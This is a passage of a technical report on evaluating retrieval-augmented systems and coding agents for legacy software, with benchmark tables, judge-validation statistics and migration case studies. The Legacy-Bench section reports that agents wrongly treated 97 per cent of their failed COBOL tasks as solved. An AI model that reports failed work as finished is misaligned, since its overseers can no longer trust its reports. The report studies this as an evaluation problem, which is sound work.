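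Running the code seems a better basis for declining to answer than a confidence score, at least for programming tasks. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) likewise argues that a system must generate and run tests to decide which tasks to decline. But OpenCoder's tests appear to be the same ones that determined its final score, which makes testing look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Many legacy systems also have few tests.

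### Questions that no file can answer

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) mainly tests finding files, but it also includes cases where the right response is to return nothing. Fifty of these are real problem reports whose solution lay outside the project. The projects' maintainers attributed these problems to another library, an external service or a mistake by the user. Qin and Xie added 32 artificial cases by pairing a report with the wrong repository.

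They tried having the system decline if the best search result scored below a threshold. With a form of keyword search that also rewards matching file paths and symbols, this rule caught all 32 wrong-repository cases but only 34 per cent of the 50 real ones. A report about the wrong project shares few words with the files, but a report about a fault in another library may name many of the project's own functions. A question about status code 7 is like the real cases, because NIGHTBILL contains that status code and a search for it will score well.

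Qin and Xie then removed the artificial cases and set the thresholds again, using the 50 real ones and 345 questions that the repositories could answer. For each search method, they chose the threshold that best balanced accuracy on the two groups, then tested it on repositories that they had not used to set it. The table shows two kinds of error: missed errors, where the system passes on a question that the repository cannot answer, and needless referrals, where it declines a question that the repository can answer.

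| Search method | Missed errors | Needless referrals | Overall success with threshold | Overall success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with paths and symbols | 42.0% | 57.7% | 29.4% | 49.9% |
| Semantic search (Jina, 0.5 billion parameters) | 6.0% | 62.3% | 33.4% | 48.9% |
| BM25 | 2.0% | 81.2% | 22.0% | 46.3% |

BM25 missed only one of the 50 cases with no answer, but it also rejected four out of five questions that it should have let through. Overall success counts correct rejections and answerable questions for which the search put a needed file among the first 20 results. By that measure, every method did better without a threshold. This is partly because the test contains seven times as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so needless rejections add up. The balance would be different for a collection with more gaps.

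The consequences of each error matter as well as the number of errors. If a wrong answer takes 16 hours to repair and referring the question to a person takes half an hour, a referral saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 1 in 32, provided that the person can answer it. That threshold might be reasonable for a change to the billing rules. For someone who only wants to know which file to open first, a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, and frequent referrals would make the system pointless. A team can therefore use different thresholds for different tasks, but only if its confidence scores separate good answers from bad ones. Raw search scores did this poorly in Qin and Xie's test.

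Even a justified referral may not recover everything that is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much better agents would perform if they received the information they asked for. Where the goal of a task was missing or ambiguous, the estimated success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points on average. The benefit was much smaller for breaches of constraints, the rules an agent must respect while working. Agents with missing context did much worse on these than agents with ambiguous context, and answering their questions would have narrowed the gap by only 0.1 points, to 33.6. For example, an agent about to rerun NIGHTBILL might ask which date to use, but it probably wouldn't ask whether a rerun is allowed on the last night of a quarter.

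## Measuring retrieval and grading answers

Counting right answers alone doesn't show a team which part of its system to improve, because a model can answer correctly without help from the search. Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *From Issues to Insights*, built a RAG system on the problem reports of Mattermost, a messaging platform, and then asked it ten questions about other subjects. The search found nothing relevant, but a small model called Zephyr still scored 0.63 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answers, because it answered from what it had learned in training.

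A wrong answer can also follow a successful search. In the SWE-QA comparison, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that semantic-search agents that found the right file but misread it had opened about four times as many files as agents that never found it. Testers therefore need to score the search results and the answers separately, on the same questions.

### Rank and token budget

Recall@k ignores the order of the results and their length. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which Shen and colleagues used in their renaming tests, scores each search as 1 divided by the position of the first needed item, or 0 if the search finds none, and averages the scores. Suppose a team asks three questions about NIGHTBILL, and the first needed item is at the top for one question, fourth for another and absent for the last. MRR is then (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. MRR ignores every needed item after the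 first, so a search with the fee paragraph at the top scores 1 even if ACCTREC is eighth.

Qin and Xie also measure the share of needed files that fit within a token budget. They add files to the prompt in ranked order until it is full, then count the needed files it contains. Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens and the needed files are NIGHTBILL and ACCTREC. The search ranks NIGHTBILL first (5,000 tokens), an unrelated report program second (4,000) and ACCTREC third (600). The report program uses up the space left after NIGHTBILL, so ACCTREC doesn't fit and the score is 0.5, whereas recall@3 would be 1.

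A file counts even if only its first token fits. When Qin and Xie tested a stricter rule that required up to 128 tokens of each file, no method's score fell by more than 0.01 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Retrieval tasks from real development records

Besides its no-answer cases, Qin and Xie's Agent Retrieval Bench (July 2026) contains 345 tasks in which a system must find particular files. The tasks come from the development records of public projects in six programming languages.

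| What the system receives | What it has to find | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a code change | Existing tests related to the change | 106 |
| A reviewer's comment and the file it concerns | Other files needed to act on the comment | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | The source files that caused the failure | 101 |
| One edit and its purpose | Other files that the edit affects | 58 |

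The gold files are ones the programmers later changed. For a reviewer's comment, they are the other files the programmers changed in response. For a failing test, Qin and Xie ran the newer tests on the older code to reproduce the failure, then used the source files changed in the eventual fix as the gold files.

A task like this can't test retrieval if the query gives away the answer. Qin and Xie froze each project as it stood before the fix. They stripped the queries of the fix, its commit number, the exact paths of the gold files and any machine-generated review suggestions. An automatic check found no remaining leaks of these kinds. They kept the error messages, since a programmer would have them.

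Gold files taken from change records can be incomplete, because the records list the files programmers edited but not every file they had to read. Someone who changes NIGHTBILL's fee calculation must understand ACCTREC but may well not edit it, in which case the gold set would omit it. Qin and Xie acknowledge that some useful files may have no label.

No method was best on every measure. The two Qwen3 models in this table do semantic search, while RepoMap ranks files by their paths, their symbols and the references between them.

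| Method | Recall@20 | MRR | Share of needed files within 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.70 | 0.234 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.63 | 0.238 | 0.34 |
| RepoMap | 0.63 | 0.216 | 0.38 |
| BM25 | 0.45 | 0.152 | 0.21 |

The best method also depended on the task. RepoMap did best at tracing failing tests to their cause, with a recall@20 of 0.84, compared with 0.51 for the smaller Qwen3 model, which did best at finding related tests. The choice of projects also affected the scores. The web framework Gin supplied 88 of the 345 tasks, and RepoMap's recall@20 fell from 0.63 to 0.46 when every project counted equally.

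A retriever that finds the right file must still find the relevant lines within it. The median gold file had 515 lines, and in the tasks with line labels, the relevant passage was typically 27 lines long. The larger Qwen3 model had the highest file recall on these tasks but ranked fourth at retrieving the right lines.

Qin and Xie also examined logs of agents that ran their own searches on 287 of the tasks. In Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never opened a gold file on 27 and 29 per cent of these tasks respectively, and GPT-5.4-mini in a simpler agent opened none on 35 per cent. A single semantic search could have found some of the files the agents missed. On 17 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 never opened a gold file but the larger Qwen3 model ranked one in its top 20. The reverse happened on 10 per cent.

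In a small pilot on 45 tasks, GPT-5.5 could explore beyond any files it was given at the start. It reached a gold file on 51 per cent of tasks with no starting files, 73 per cent with randomly chosen wrong files, and 80 per cent with files chosen by a combined search. Much of the gain apparently came from having any files at all, or from the longer exploration that followed, so a test that compares retrieval only with no starting files may overstate how much the search helps. Each condition ran only once per task, so the gap between 73 and 80 per cent could easily be chance.

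None of this shows whether finding the files leads to a successful repair. The agents in the pilot could search, read and submit a list of files, but couldn't edit or test anything. Qin and Xie say they make no claim about repairs.

### Better recall, fewer repairs

In August, *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) tested that link on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that a correct repair must pass. The model received 12 retrieved chunks and had one attempt at each repair, without tools. In one setting, the search could return only one chunk per file, so the chunks came from about 12 files. The other setting had no limit, and the chunks typically came from about five files.

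| | One chunk per file | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold file among the chunks | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| Solved by gpt-5.6-sol | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| Solved by Qwen3.6-27B | 9.2% | 12.8% |

The limit improved recall but reduced the number of repairs, probably because one chunk from the right file often misses the lines that matter. With such a limit, a search on NIGHTBILL could return the fee calculation at line 470 without the exemption at line 405, and NIGHTBILL would still count as found for file recall.

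The effect reversed with BM25, where removing the limit lowered the share of solved problems by 3.2 points. Adkins and Trapaidze detected no effect in agents that could open files freely, and only a small, statistically uncertain one in a test across four programming languages. Removing the limit also changed which files the model saw, so they can't attribute the whole gain to having more of each file. The result is a good reason to check any change to the search against completed tasks as well as recall, but it doesn't justify dropping such limits everywhere.

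### Ways of grading an answer

Running tests is usually the best way to grade code, because tests check what the code does. Measures of similarity to a reference solution can make a helpful change look harmful. In *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (Ke, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models from 2024 tried to repair 300 faulty Python programs. Adding BM25 retrieval raised their pass rate, weighted towards harder problems, from 64.0 to 76.5 per cent, but lowered their CodeBLEU score, which measures similarity to the reference code, from 66.3 to 46.4. The retrieved code had apparently led the models to repairs that worked but looked different from the reference.

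Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A new version of NIGHTBILL could pass every test and still charge accounts with status code 7 if no test includes such an account. Tests also can't grade an explanation, which is what many people want from a system like this.

Testers usually grade an explanation by comparing it with a reference answer. Pöttgen and colleagues rejected automatic scores based on shared words or embeddings because they penalized correct paraphrases and missed small factual errors, such as a file limit of "500MB" instead of "50MB". Such scores would probably also miss the difference between a $50 fee limit and a $75 one.

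Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but the options help the model, as the large gap in IBM's COBOL tests showed.

Expert reviewers can recognise a correct answer that differs from the reference answer, or notice that an answer leaves out an exception. But expert review is slow, and experts disagree. For an old system, there may be only one person who still knows it well enough to grade the answers, in which case nobody can check that person's grading.

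A model judge is cheaper than human graders and can grade thousands of answers. Its value depends on how closely its grades match those of competent people.

### Checking a model judge

In the SWE-QA comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer, giving it 0 to 10 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The final score was twice the total, for a maximum of 100, and the pass mark was 70.

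Correctness makes up only a fifth of this score, so an answer with 0 for correctness and 9 for everything else would pass with 72. A sensible judge would rarely grade like that, since a wrong answer usually loses marks for reasoning too. When Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared correctness alone, semantic search still led for every model. The pass mark affected the size of the lead more than its direction. For Gemini 3 Flash, moving the pass mark between 50 and 90 changed the lead from 28 to 63 percentage points.

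To validate the judge, three software engineers from outside the research team graded 800 of the answers without knowing which model or search method had produced them. The judge's verdict matched the engineers' majority verdict on 84.0 per cent of the answers. Agreement among the engineers was 88.5 per cent.

Raw percentages can flatter a judge. If 90 per cent of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect grader 90 per cent of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

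kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. For the judge in the SWE-QA comparison, kappa was 0.74, which implies a chance agreement of about 38.5 per cent, because (0.84 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.74. Among the three engineers, kappa was 0.81.

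The judge therefore agreed with the engineers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. That is good enough for comparing two systems over hundreds of questions, but much less reassuring for a single answer, because the judge and the majority disagreed on about one answer in six. Agreement was also lower for the delegating agent's answers (0.69) than for the semantic-search agent's (0.78), so a judge validated on one system may be less accurate on another. A judge that relies on a reference answer will also repeat any error in it. If the reference takes its fee limit from the 2011 guide, the judge will probably mark the correct answer, $75, as wrong.

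Pöttgen and colleagues tried an easier check in January. They shuffled the reference answers for ten questions about Mattermost, so that each question had the wrong one, and ran the judge again. The five tested models scored between 0.68 and 0.90 with the right references and between 0.03 and 0.23 with the wrong ones.

The drop shows that the judge was using the references and wasn't just rewarding fluent text. But the scores should have been close to zero, and 0.23 suggests that the judge sometimes gave credit for an answer to a different question. The judge was Granite 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters that was also one of the five models under test. A completely unrelated reference is also easy to spot, so a harder check would change only one detail, such as a fee limit, and test whether the score falls.

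### Memorised public code

Most tests in this field use popular open-source projects, which models have very probably seen in training. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this prior exposure helps by asking models the same questions about ten Python projects under three conditions. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for four models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

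| Questions | No access to the project | Code without documentation | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 based on the documentation | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Individual models scored between 0.44 and 0.68 without seeing any of the project. These scores aren't the share of questions answered correctly, because a third of each score was for specificity, meaning references to particular files and functions, which a model can name from memory or invent. On the documentation questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 4.05 out of 5 for specificity without access to the project, but only 3.05 for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't check their judge, GPT-5.4, against human graders, so the differences between conditions are more dependable than the absolute scores.

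Memorization may also explain why removing the documentation made so little difference. A model that was trained on a project's manual can recall some of it when the manual is missing. It can't do that for a company's private manual, so removing that manual could make a larger difference.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for memorised tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Experts showed a model each problem report a little at a time, without the code, and noted any details the model supplied before the prompt contained them. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks. On more than 18 per cent, each model recalled part of the actual repair or its tests, which is firmer evidence of memorisation because a model can sometimes guess from a description which file is at fault.

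They then disguised the projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Pass rates for four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them most. On tasks newer than the models, the same changes left pass rates unchanged, which suggests that the models had been relying on familiar names. The effect of renaming wouldn't prove memorisation on its own, because names also help a model understand unfamiliar code.

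The agents also took more steps on the disguised projects, and more than 80 per cent of the extra steps were exploration. An agent that has seen a project in training already has some idea where to look, but it would have no such knowledge of NIGHTBILL.

Some recent models reproduce public code at length. *E2E-SWE*, a September 2026 test in which models rebuild a whole project from a specification, measures how many of the 12-token sequences in the new code also occur in the original. More than half of Claude Fable 5's sequences matched on 30 of 186 tasks, and more than three-quarters matched on 13. Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded half on only two tasks. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions about code, with some model answers almost identical to the accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers.

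Evaluators often check whether a model is answering from memory by comparing its results on older questions with those on questions written after its training ended. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks at June 2024, and pass rates on the newer ones were only 3.5 per cent lower on average. This is weak evidence that memory matters little, because there were only 96 newer tasks, and they may not have been new to models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had probably trained on text from well after June 2024.

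Memorisation seems to distort comparisons less than absolute scores. When Ke and colleagues repeated their tests on 100 problems published after January 2025, every score fell, but the ranking of the search methods stayed the same. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues split their 15 projects into 12 from SWE-bench and three from a later collection. Semantic search led by 12.7 points on the first group and 15.9 on the second. Three projects are too few to establish a trend, but a wider lead on less familiar code would make sense if memory helps an agent more when it explores the files than when it searches an index.

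### Changing one part at a time

A RAG system has several parts, and a single overall score doesn't show which one needs work. Ke and colleagues separately varied the wording of the query, the search method, the processing of the results and the model that writes the answer. They also ran each task with no retrieval and with oracle retrieval, to show how much difference retrieval could make. The table gives weighted pass rates on 300 programming problems, with three retrieved documents.

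| Part changed | Setting | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search | None | 15.2% |
| Search | BM25 | 38.0% |
| Search | Best of six semantic searches | 35.6% |
| Search | BM25 and semantic search combined | 33.5% |
| Search | Oracle retrieval | 56.0% |
| Query | Original wording | 38.4% |
| Query | Shortened by DeepSeek-V3 | 27.9% |
| Query | Expanded by DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7% |
| Order of BM25's results | Rearranged by a BGE model | 33.4% |
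| Order of BM25's results | Rearranged by a Qwen3 model | 34.7% |

BM25 achieved a little over half of the gain possible with oracle retrieval, so better search could still have helped a good deal. Rewriting the question and reordering the results both hurt performance. On a different task, summarizing code with meaningless names, expanding the query raised the score by about 8 per cent, presumably because the original query had so few useful words.

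Oracle retrieval isn't always an upper limit on performance. In the repair task it reached 70.0 per cent, while BM25 reached 76.5 per cent. The passages an experimenter considers ideal may not be the ones that help a model most.

Ke and colleagues conclude that the choice of search method often matters more than the choice of model. Their document collection may have biased the results towards that conclusion, and towards BM25 keyword search in particular. About 84 per cent of the documents retrieved for the programming problems came from a set of past contest problems with solutions. The researchers removed any document that contained an exact copy of a test solution, but a copy with one renamed variable would have stayed in, and keyword search is good at finding near-copies. A company's manuals and COBOL programs contain few such ready-made answers. Merging keyword and semantic search didn't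 help in Ke and colleagues' tests, though it did on WeChat's code and in Xue and colleagues' tests.

Varying one part at a time can also miss combinations. Most settings did best with three documents and levelled off or got worse with five, but results with the shortened query were still improving at five. Comparing every query at three documents therefore put the shortened query at a disadvantage.

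## Trials on working systems

Ke and colleagues could grade every program automatically because their problems came with tests. A team with a legacy system may have neither tests nor a list of right answers. If the team is moving the system to a new language, it can still run the old program and compare its results with the new program's. If the team only wants answers to questions, a person usually has to read and judge each answer.

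### A Fortran simulator with no test suite

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how the company, which sells language models and coding agents, helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. The program, a reservoir simulator, had no test suite or central documentation.

Variable names in Fortran 77 have at most six characters, and a misspelled name silently creates a new variable. Subroutines exchange data through COMMON blocks, areas of memory that the whole program can read and change. Mistral wanted the C++ version to have a modern structure, so nobody could check it by comparing the two programs line by line.

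Mistral therefore built a numerical comparison before the migration started:

1. Agents added lines to the Fortran program that saved the values of its variables at chosen points.
2. A test framework loaded these snapshots into C++.
3. The results of each new C++ module had to equal those of the Fortran code.

The client's reservoir engineers chose critical intermediate values to compare, as well as the final results. In one run, for example, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ module had to reproduce that figure. A wrong density narrows the search for the error from 40,000 lines to a small part of the program.

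Documenting the program came next. The existing documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. A parser mapped the program as a tree of subroutine calls, and more than 100 agents documented the code. They started with the subroutines that call no others and worked upwards, as Lei and colleagues did with COBOL. Each agent could retrieve the relevant PDFs, so this part of the project was a form of RAG. Another agent regularly reviewed the new documentation and ordered corrections.

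Mistral advises organising the documentation before migrating the code. One good reason is that the new design depends on what the variables mean. In Mistral's example, the C++ code gathers the arrays PTAB, ROG and DROG into one object, with fields called pressure, density and slope. An agent can't learn from a numerical comparison that these arrays belong together. The comparison doesn't test the documentation either, so a wrong explanation could go unnoticed even if every number matched.

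The migration from Fortran to C++ took three attempts. In the first, one agent per subroutine worked alone for a week. The resulting code worked but kept the structure of the Fortran, including its shared memory and tangled jumps. In the second, planner, coder, tester and quality reviewer agents worked together on each module. The code was much better, but the agents eventually got stuck on bugs and nobody was available to help. In the third, a person ran the coder, tester and reviewer agents module by module and stepped in when they stalled.

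The code from the first attempt worked but was hardly any easier to maintain, which a numerical comparison would not detect. The three attempts differed in how Mistral organised the agents, so comparing them can't show how much the documentation helped. Anthropic, another supplier, also expects the speed of a project to depend on people. Its *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish the coding in months, but organisations still need time to manage the change.

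### What matching outputs can prove

If two programs give the same output for every input in a test set, they are equivalent on those inputs but may still differ on any other.

Suppose NIGHTBILL charges 1.5 per cent of an overdue balance, up to the $75 limit. A model rewrites it in Java but uses the $50 limit from the 2011 guide. Both versions charge the same fee on every balance up to about $3,333. A comparison on 10,000 accounts would find no difference if no balance exceeded that amount.

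*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes a way to find test inputs that reach more of the code when a model has translated a COBOL program into Java. Both versions run on ordinary computers, with mocks (simple stand-ins) in place of mainframe services. An agent varies the data that the mocks supply, trying to reach every branch, meaning every possible outcome of a decision in the code. When it can't reach any more branches, an analyser identifies the condition blocking it.

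Lingamneni tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. The tests reached nearly all the branches in two open-source programs and 91.9 per cent in an internal one that resembled production code. The Java output matched the COBOL output in every accepted test. But about 8 per cent of the internal program's branches never ran, so the comparison would miss any rule in those branches that the Java version left out. Omitted rules were the most common failure in the migration by Alves and colleagues.

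Tests that reach every branch could still miss errors. COBOL normally drops surplus digits unless the programmer asks for rounding, so NIGHTBILL would cut a calculated fee of $62.505 on a balance of $4,167 to $62.50, while a Java version that rounds would charge $62.51. On a balance of $1,000 both would charge exactly $15, so a test using only that balance would run the same lines of code and miss the error.

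This kind of comparison also preserves old faults because, like the differential testing in PRAXIS, it treats the old program as correct. If the $75 limit is a typing error, a version with the right limit would fail the comparison. A faithful translation would also keep the double billing after a quarter-end rerun. The team needs a separate list of behaviours it wants to change, with expected results from someone who knows the business.

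All this assumes that the old program can run somewhere convenient. In April, Cognition (2026), which sells a coding agent, noted that leading agents work on Linux machines, where they can read mainframe COBOL but can't run or test it because the job control scripts, databases and file systems it depends on aren't there. Mocks can replace these, but the tests then assume that the mocks behave like the real systems. If a mock returns records in the wrong order, both versions of the program receive them in that order, and their outputs may still match.

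### OpenAI's tests on old languages

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on 19 October 2026, introduces two evaluations that test different parts of maintaining old software. OpenAI says this software is hard to maintain because the documentation may be incomplete, the original developers may have left, and important business rules may remain only in the code.

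In MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used public engine, from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4 per cent of the tests on average. The languages include COBOL and Fortran, but a model could do poorly in any one language and still reach this average. The average also does not measure how many engines were finished, and an engine that fails one test in eight is not ready for use.

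The score is good evidence that a current model can write a large program in an old language, but not that it can find undocumented rules, because there is no old program to investigate. SQLite's manual and source code are public, and the model has very probably seen both in training.

OpenAI's COBOL migration evaluation is closer to legacy work. The model has to translate an existing program into another language while preserving its behaviour. In such a task, the code given to the model contains the rules, whether or not anyone documented them. A faithful translation of NIGHTBILL would have to skip accounts with status code 7, but the model would not need to explain why or know the night shift's rule about reruns.

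Vals AI's *Code Migration* benchmark tests whether models can reimplement working programs in another language. In late October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2 and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7. Vals AI has since revised the tests, so these figures may not carry over to the current version.

Agents can miss errors in their code even when they are able to run it. *Legacy-Bench*, a benchmark from Factory, another supplier of coding agents, tested models from early 2026 on old languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2 per cent on Java 7 but only 18.1 per cent on COBOL. The agents compiled their code, ran it and looked at the output, but in 97 per cent of the failures they wrongly treated the task as solved. Running a program shows whether it is correct only if there is a correct result to compare with its output, such as the saved Fortran values that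 Mistral's agents had.

### Troubleshooting manuals at a shipbuilder

In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) tested RAG on the manuals of the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. The more than 100 manuals each contain hundreds of procedures for dealing with faults. They document equipment, not code, but they share a problem with old software: many entries look alike. For example, when the readings from a pump's vibration sensor disappear, one procedure is to check the cable and another is to replace the sensor.

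The researchers picked 25 faults at random and asked about each in four ways, making 100 questions. Each version used either the manual's technical terms or vaguer synonyms, and either named the right document or didn't. To keep the manuals private, they ran small models (3 or 7 billion parameters) locally. Each model received the four passages that semantic search ranked highest.

The search was poor. It returned the right passage 41 per cent of the time when questions used the manual's terms and 19 per cent when they were vaguer. For five of the 25 faults, it never found the right passage, even when the question used the manual's terms.

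The researchers then read the answers of the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They repeated the test after removing the correct procedure from the collection but keeping the description of the fault. The table leaves out answers that gave only some of the steps.

| Question | All steps given | Wrong | All steps given, procedure removed | Wrong, procedure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
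| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 8% | 36% | 52% |
| Vaguer terms, document named | 48% | 36% | 28% | 52% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 44% | 36% | 16% | 68% |
| Vaguer terms, no document named | 24% | 56% | 12% | 72% |

The wording of the question made a large difference. An experienced operator who knew the terms and the right manual seldom got a wrong answer, while a newcomer who knew neither got one more than half the time. Even complete answers needed care, because seven of the 16 given to the best-worded questions also contained extra steps.

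The model sometimes gave a complete answer without the right passage, partly because some procedures, such as replacing a faulty sensor, are easy to guess. The meaning of a private status code is harder to guess. With no manuals at all, the model gave every step for 28 per cent of the best-worded questions. Rossi and colleagues think guessed procedures can be useful when the documented one is missing, but warn that operators must check them. Many of the wrong answers applied the procedure for one fault to another, or combined several procedures into one.

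The automatic grading missed much of this. Three other small models scored each answer for similarity to the correct procedure. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with human grades (0.34 to 0.48), although combining them raised the correlation to 0.69. When the questions became vaguer, the models' scores fell only a little, while the share of answers that people judged wrong rose from 8 to 56 per cent.

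A measure based on shared wording was no better. Removing the correct procedure lowered the score by less than 10 per cent on average across the three models, and Rossi and colleagues concluded that the models could still suggest the right procedure in most cases. But when they read Qwen's answers themselves, they found that at least half were wrong for every type of question, which contradicts that conclusion. No Fincantieri staff took part in this assessment, and nobody carried out the suggested repairs.

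### Questions about a scientific library

Nobile and colleagues tested their pipeline on IPPL, the C++ particle library, which has readable names and current code. Their best model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, but scores varied widely by type of question. Across all seven models, answers about how to use IPPL's functions averaged 0.88 out of 1, with half a point for a partly right answer. Answers about building and installing the library averaged only 0.37, and 19 of the 35 were wrong.

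The choice of files may explain part of this failure. The pipeline indexes only C++ files and three types of text file, so it leaves out instructions in other files, such as shell scripts. An index of NIGHTBILL that included only COBOL and text files would likewise omit the nightly JCL script. A person could test an installation answer by following it and seeing whether the library builds. In the trial, GPT-5.5 graded the answers only by comparing them with reference answers, and Nobile and colleagues did not have people check the grades.

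They also asked three of the models the same questions through Claude Code, which searched the files directly:

| Model | Score with the prepared index | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 0.720 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.675 | 0.665 |

For the two Qwen models, the retrieval method mattered more than model size. However, the comparison probably favours the index, because the pipeline handled one question at a time. By contrast, the Claude Code instructions required the model to work through the whole list and keep saving its progress to a file, which is a lot for a model with 7 billion parameters to manage.

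### Retrieval or an executable check

In the migrations, success depended mainly on an executable check. If Mistral's agents misread a PDF or wrote a faulty module, they could use the numerical comparison to detect the error and try again, as long as the error changed a value that the comparison covered. Retrieval still helped them understand the code, but a failed search was more likely to slow them down than to cause a wrong result.

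The trials at Fincantieri and on IPPL had no such safeguard. When the search returned the wrong passage, the model usually had only its general knowledge to rely on, and any error reached the reader unchecked. Rossi and colleagues recommend always showing the sources with the answer. This lets an operator recognise a passage about the wrong pump, but it doesn't reveal a passage that the search missed. The WeChat study is an intermediate case, because its code could in principle be run, but the researchers graded it by similarity and by developers' opinions.

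These trials used different models and tasks, and none removed the check while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them exactly how much the check contributed. But the reason for the difference in results is clear enough, and a team can use it by turning some questions into tests. To find out which accounts are exempt from late fees, it could run a copy of NIGHTBILL on overdue accounts that are identical except for their status codes, covering every possible code. This would reveal the exemption for code 7 even if the search had missed it, but not the reason for the exemption.

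### How companies check their systems

To test their systems, many companies have relied on people reading the answers. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025. Most of the systems answered questions from internal documents, although one was meant to automate legacy systems. Twelve of the 13 practitioners rated their system below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 7 is roughly a prototype working in real conditions. The companies all came from the researchers' own contacts, and companies may well have moved on since the interviews.

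Eight of the practitioners described manual evaluation, usually based on the testers' own experience. Two of the eight had a group of testers work through a fixed set of questions, which makes it easier to compare versions of a system. Some companies also added buttons for rating answers or counted daily requests. Request counts may show that people like a system, but silent failures wouldn't lower them.

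Only two companies had automated their evaluation. One used a model to score qualities such as accuracy and tone. The other had replaced one component of an existing workflow and tested it on anonymised past queries, scoring each result as right or wrong. This is close to comparing old and new outputs, and the company could do it because it had records of past queries and the task had clear answers.

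Brehme and colleagues suggest that automation was rare because test questions for a specialised field are expensive to collect and soon go out of date. Manual checking also takes continuing work, because the practitioners advised re-evaluating a system after any change to its data or settings. One had found that even a slight change to the instructions in the prompt could disrupt the whole system. If every evaluation takes an expert several days, a company will be tempted to skip some.

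## Designing a feasibility test

A company can't take its test questions or pass mark from published studies, because none of them used its files. Official guidance also leaves both to the organisation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute, offers a four-stage method for building a custom assessment. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator on testing before release, rejects a universal baseline. A suitable test for a system that answers questions about NIGHTBILL has five steps.

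### Step 1: Name the use and the cost of an error

A feasibility test needs a task as specific as "explain a billing rule to a programmer", because "help with old code" is too vague to test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, likewise tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start.

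The use determines how many errors the company can afford. Silent failures matter most, since nobody corrects them in time. If the system saves *s* hours per request on average, and each silent failure costs *c* hours, the company breaks even when the share of silent failures is s/c. The figures for NIGHTBILL might look like this:

| Use | Time saved per request | Cost of a silent failure | Break-even rate |
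|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the file to open first | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Explaining a rule to a programmer | 1 hour | 20 hours | 5% |
| Changing billing code without review | 8 hours | 800 hours | 1% |

The 800 hours would cover finding the wrong charges, refunding customers and answering their complaints. Some costs, such as a fine from a regulator, don't convert well into hours, so a manager has to judge them separately.

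How reliable the system must be depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Step 2: Draw the questions from past tickets

Old support tickets and change requests show what people really ask. The team should pick them at random from a fixed period, because people choosing by hand tend to favor questions the system can answer. It should also remove the eventual solution from each ticket and from the files, as Qin and Xie did for their retrieval tasks.

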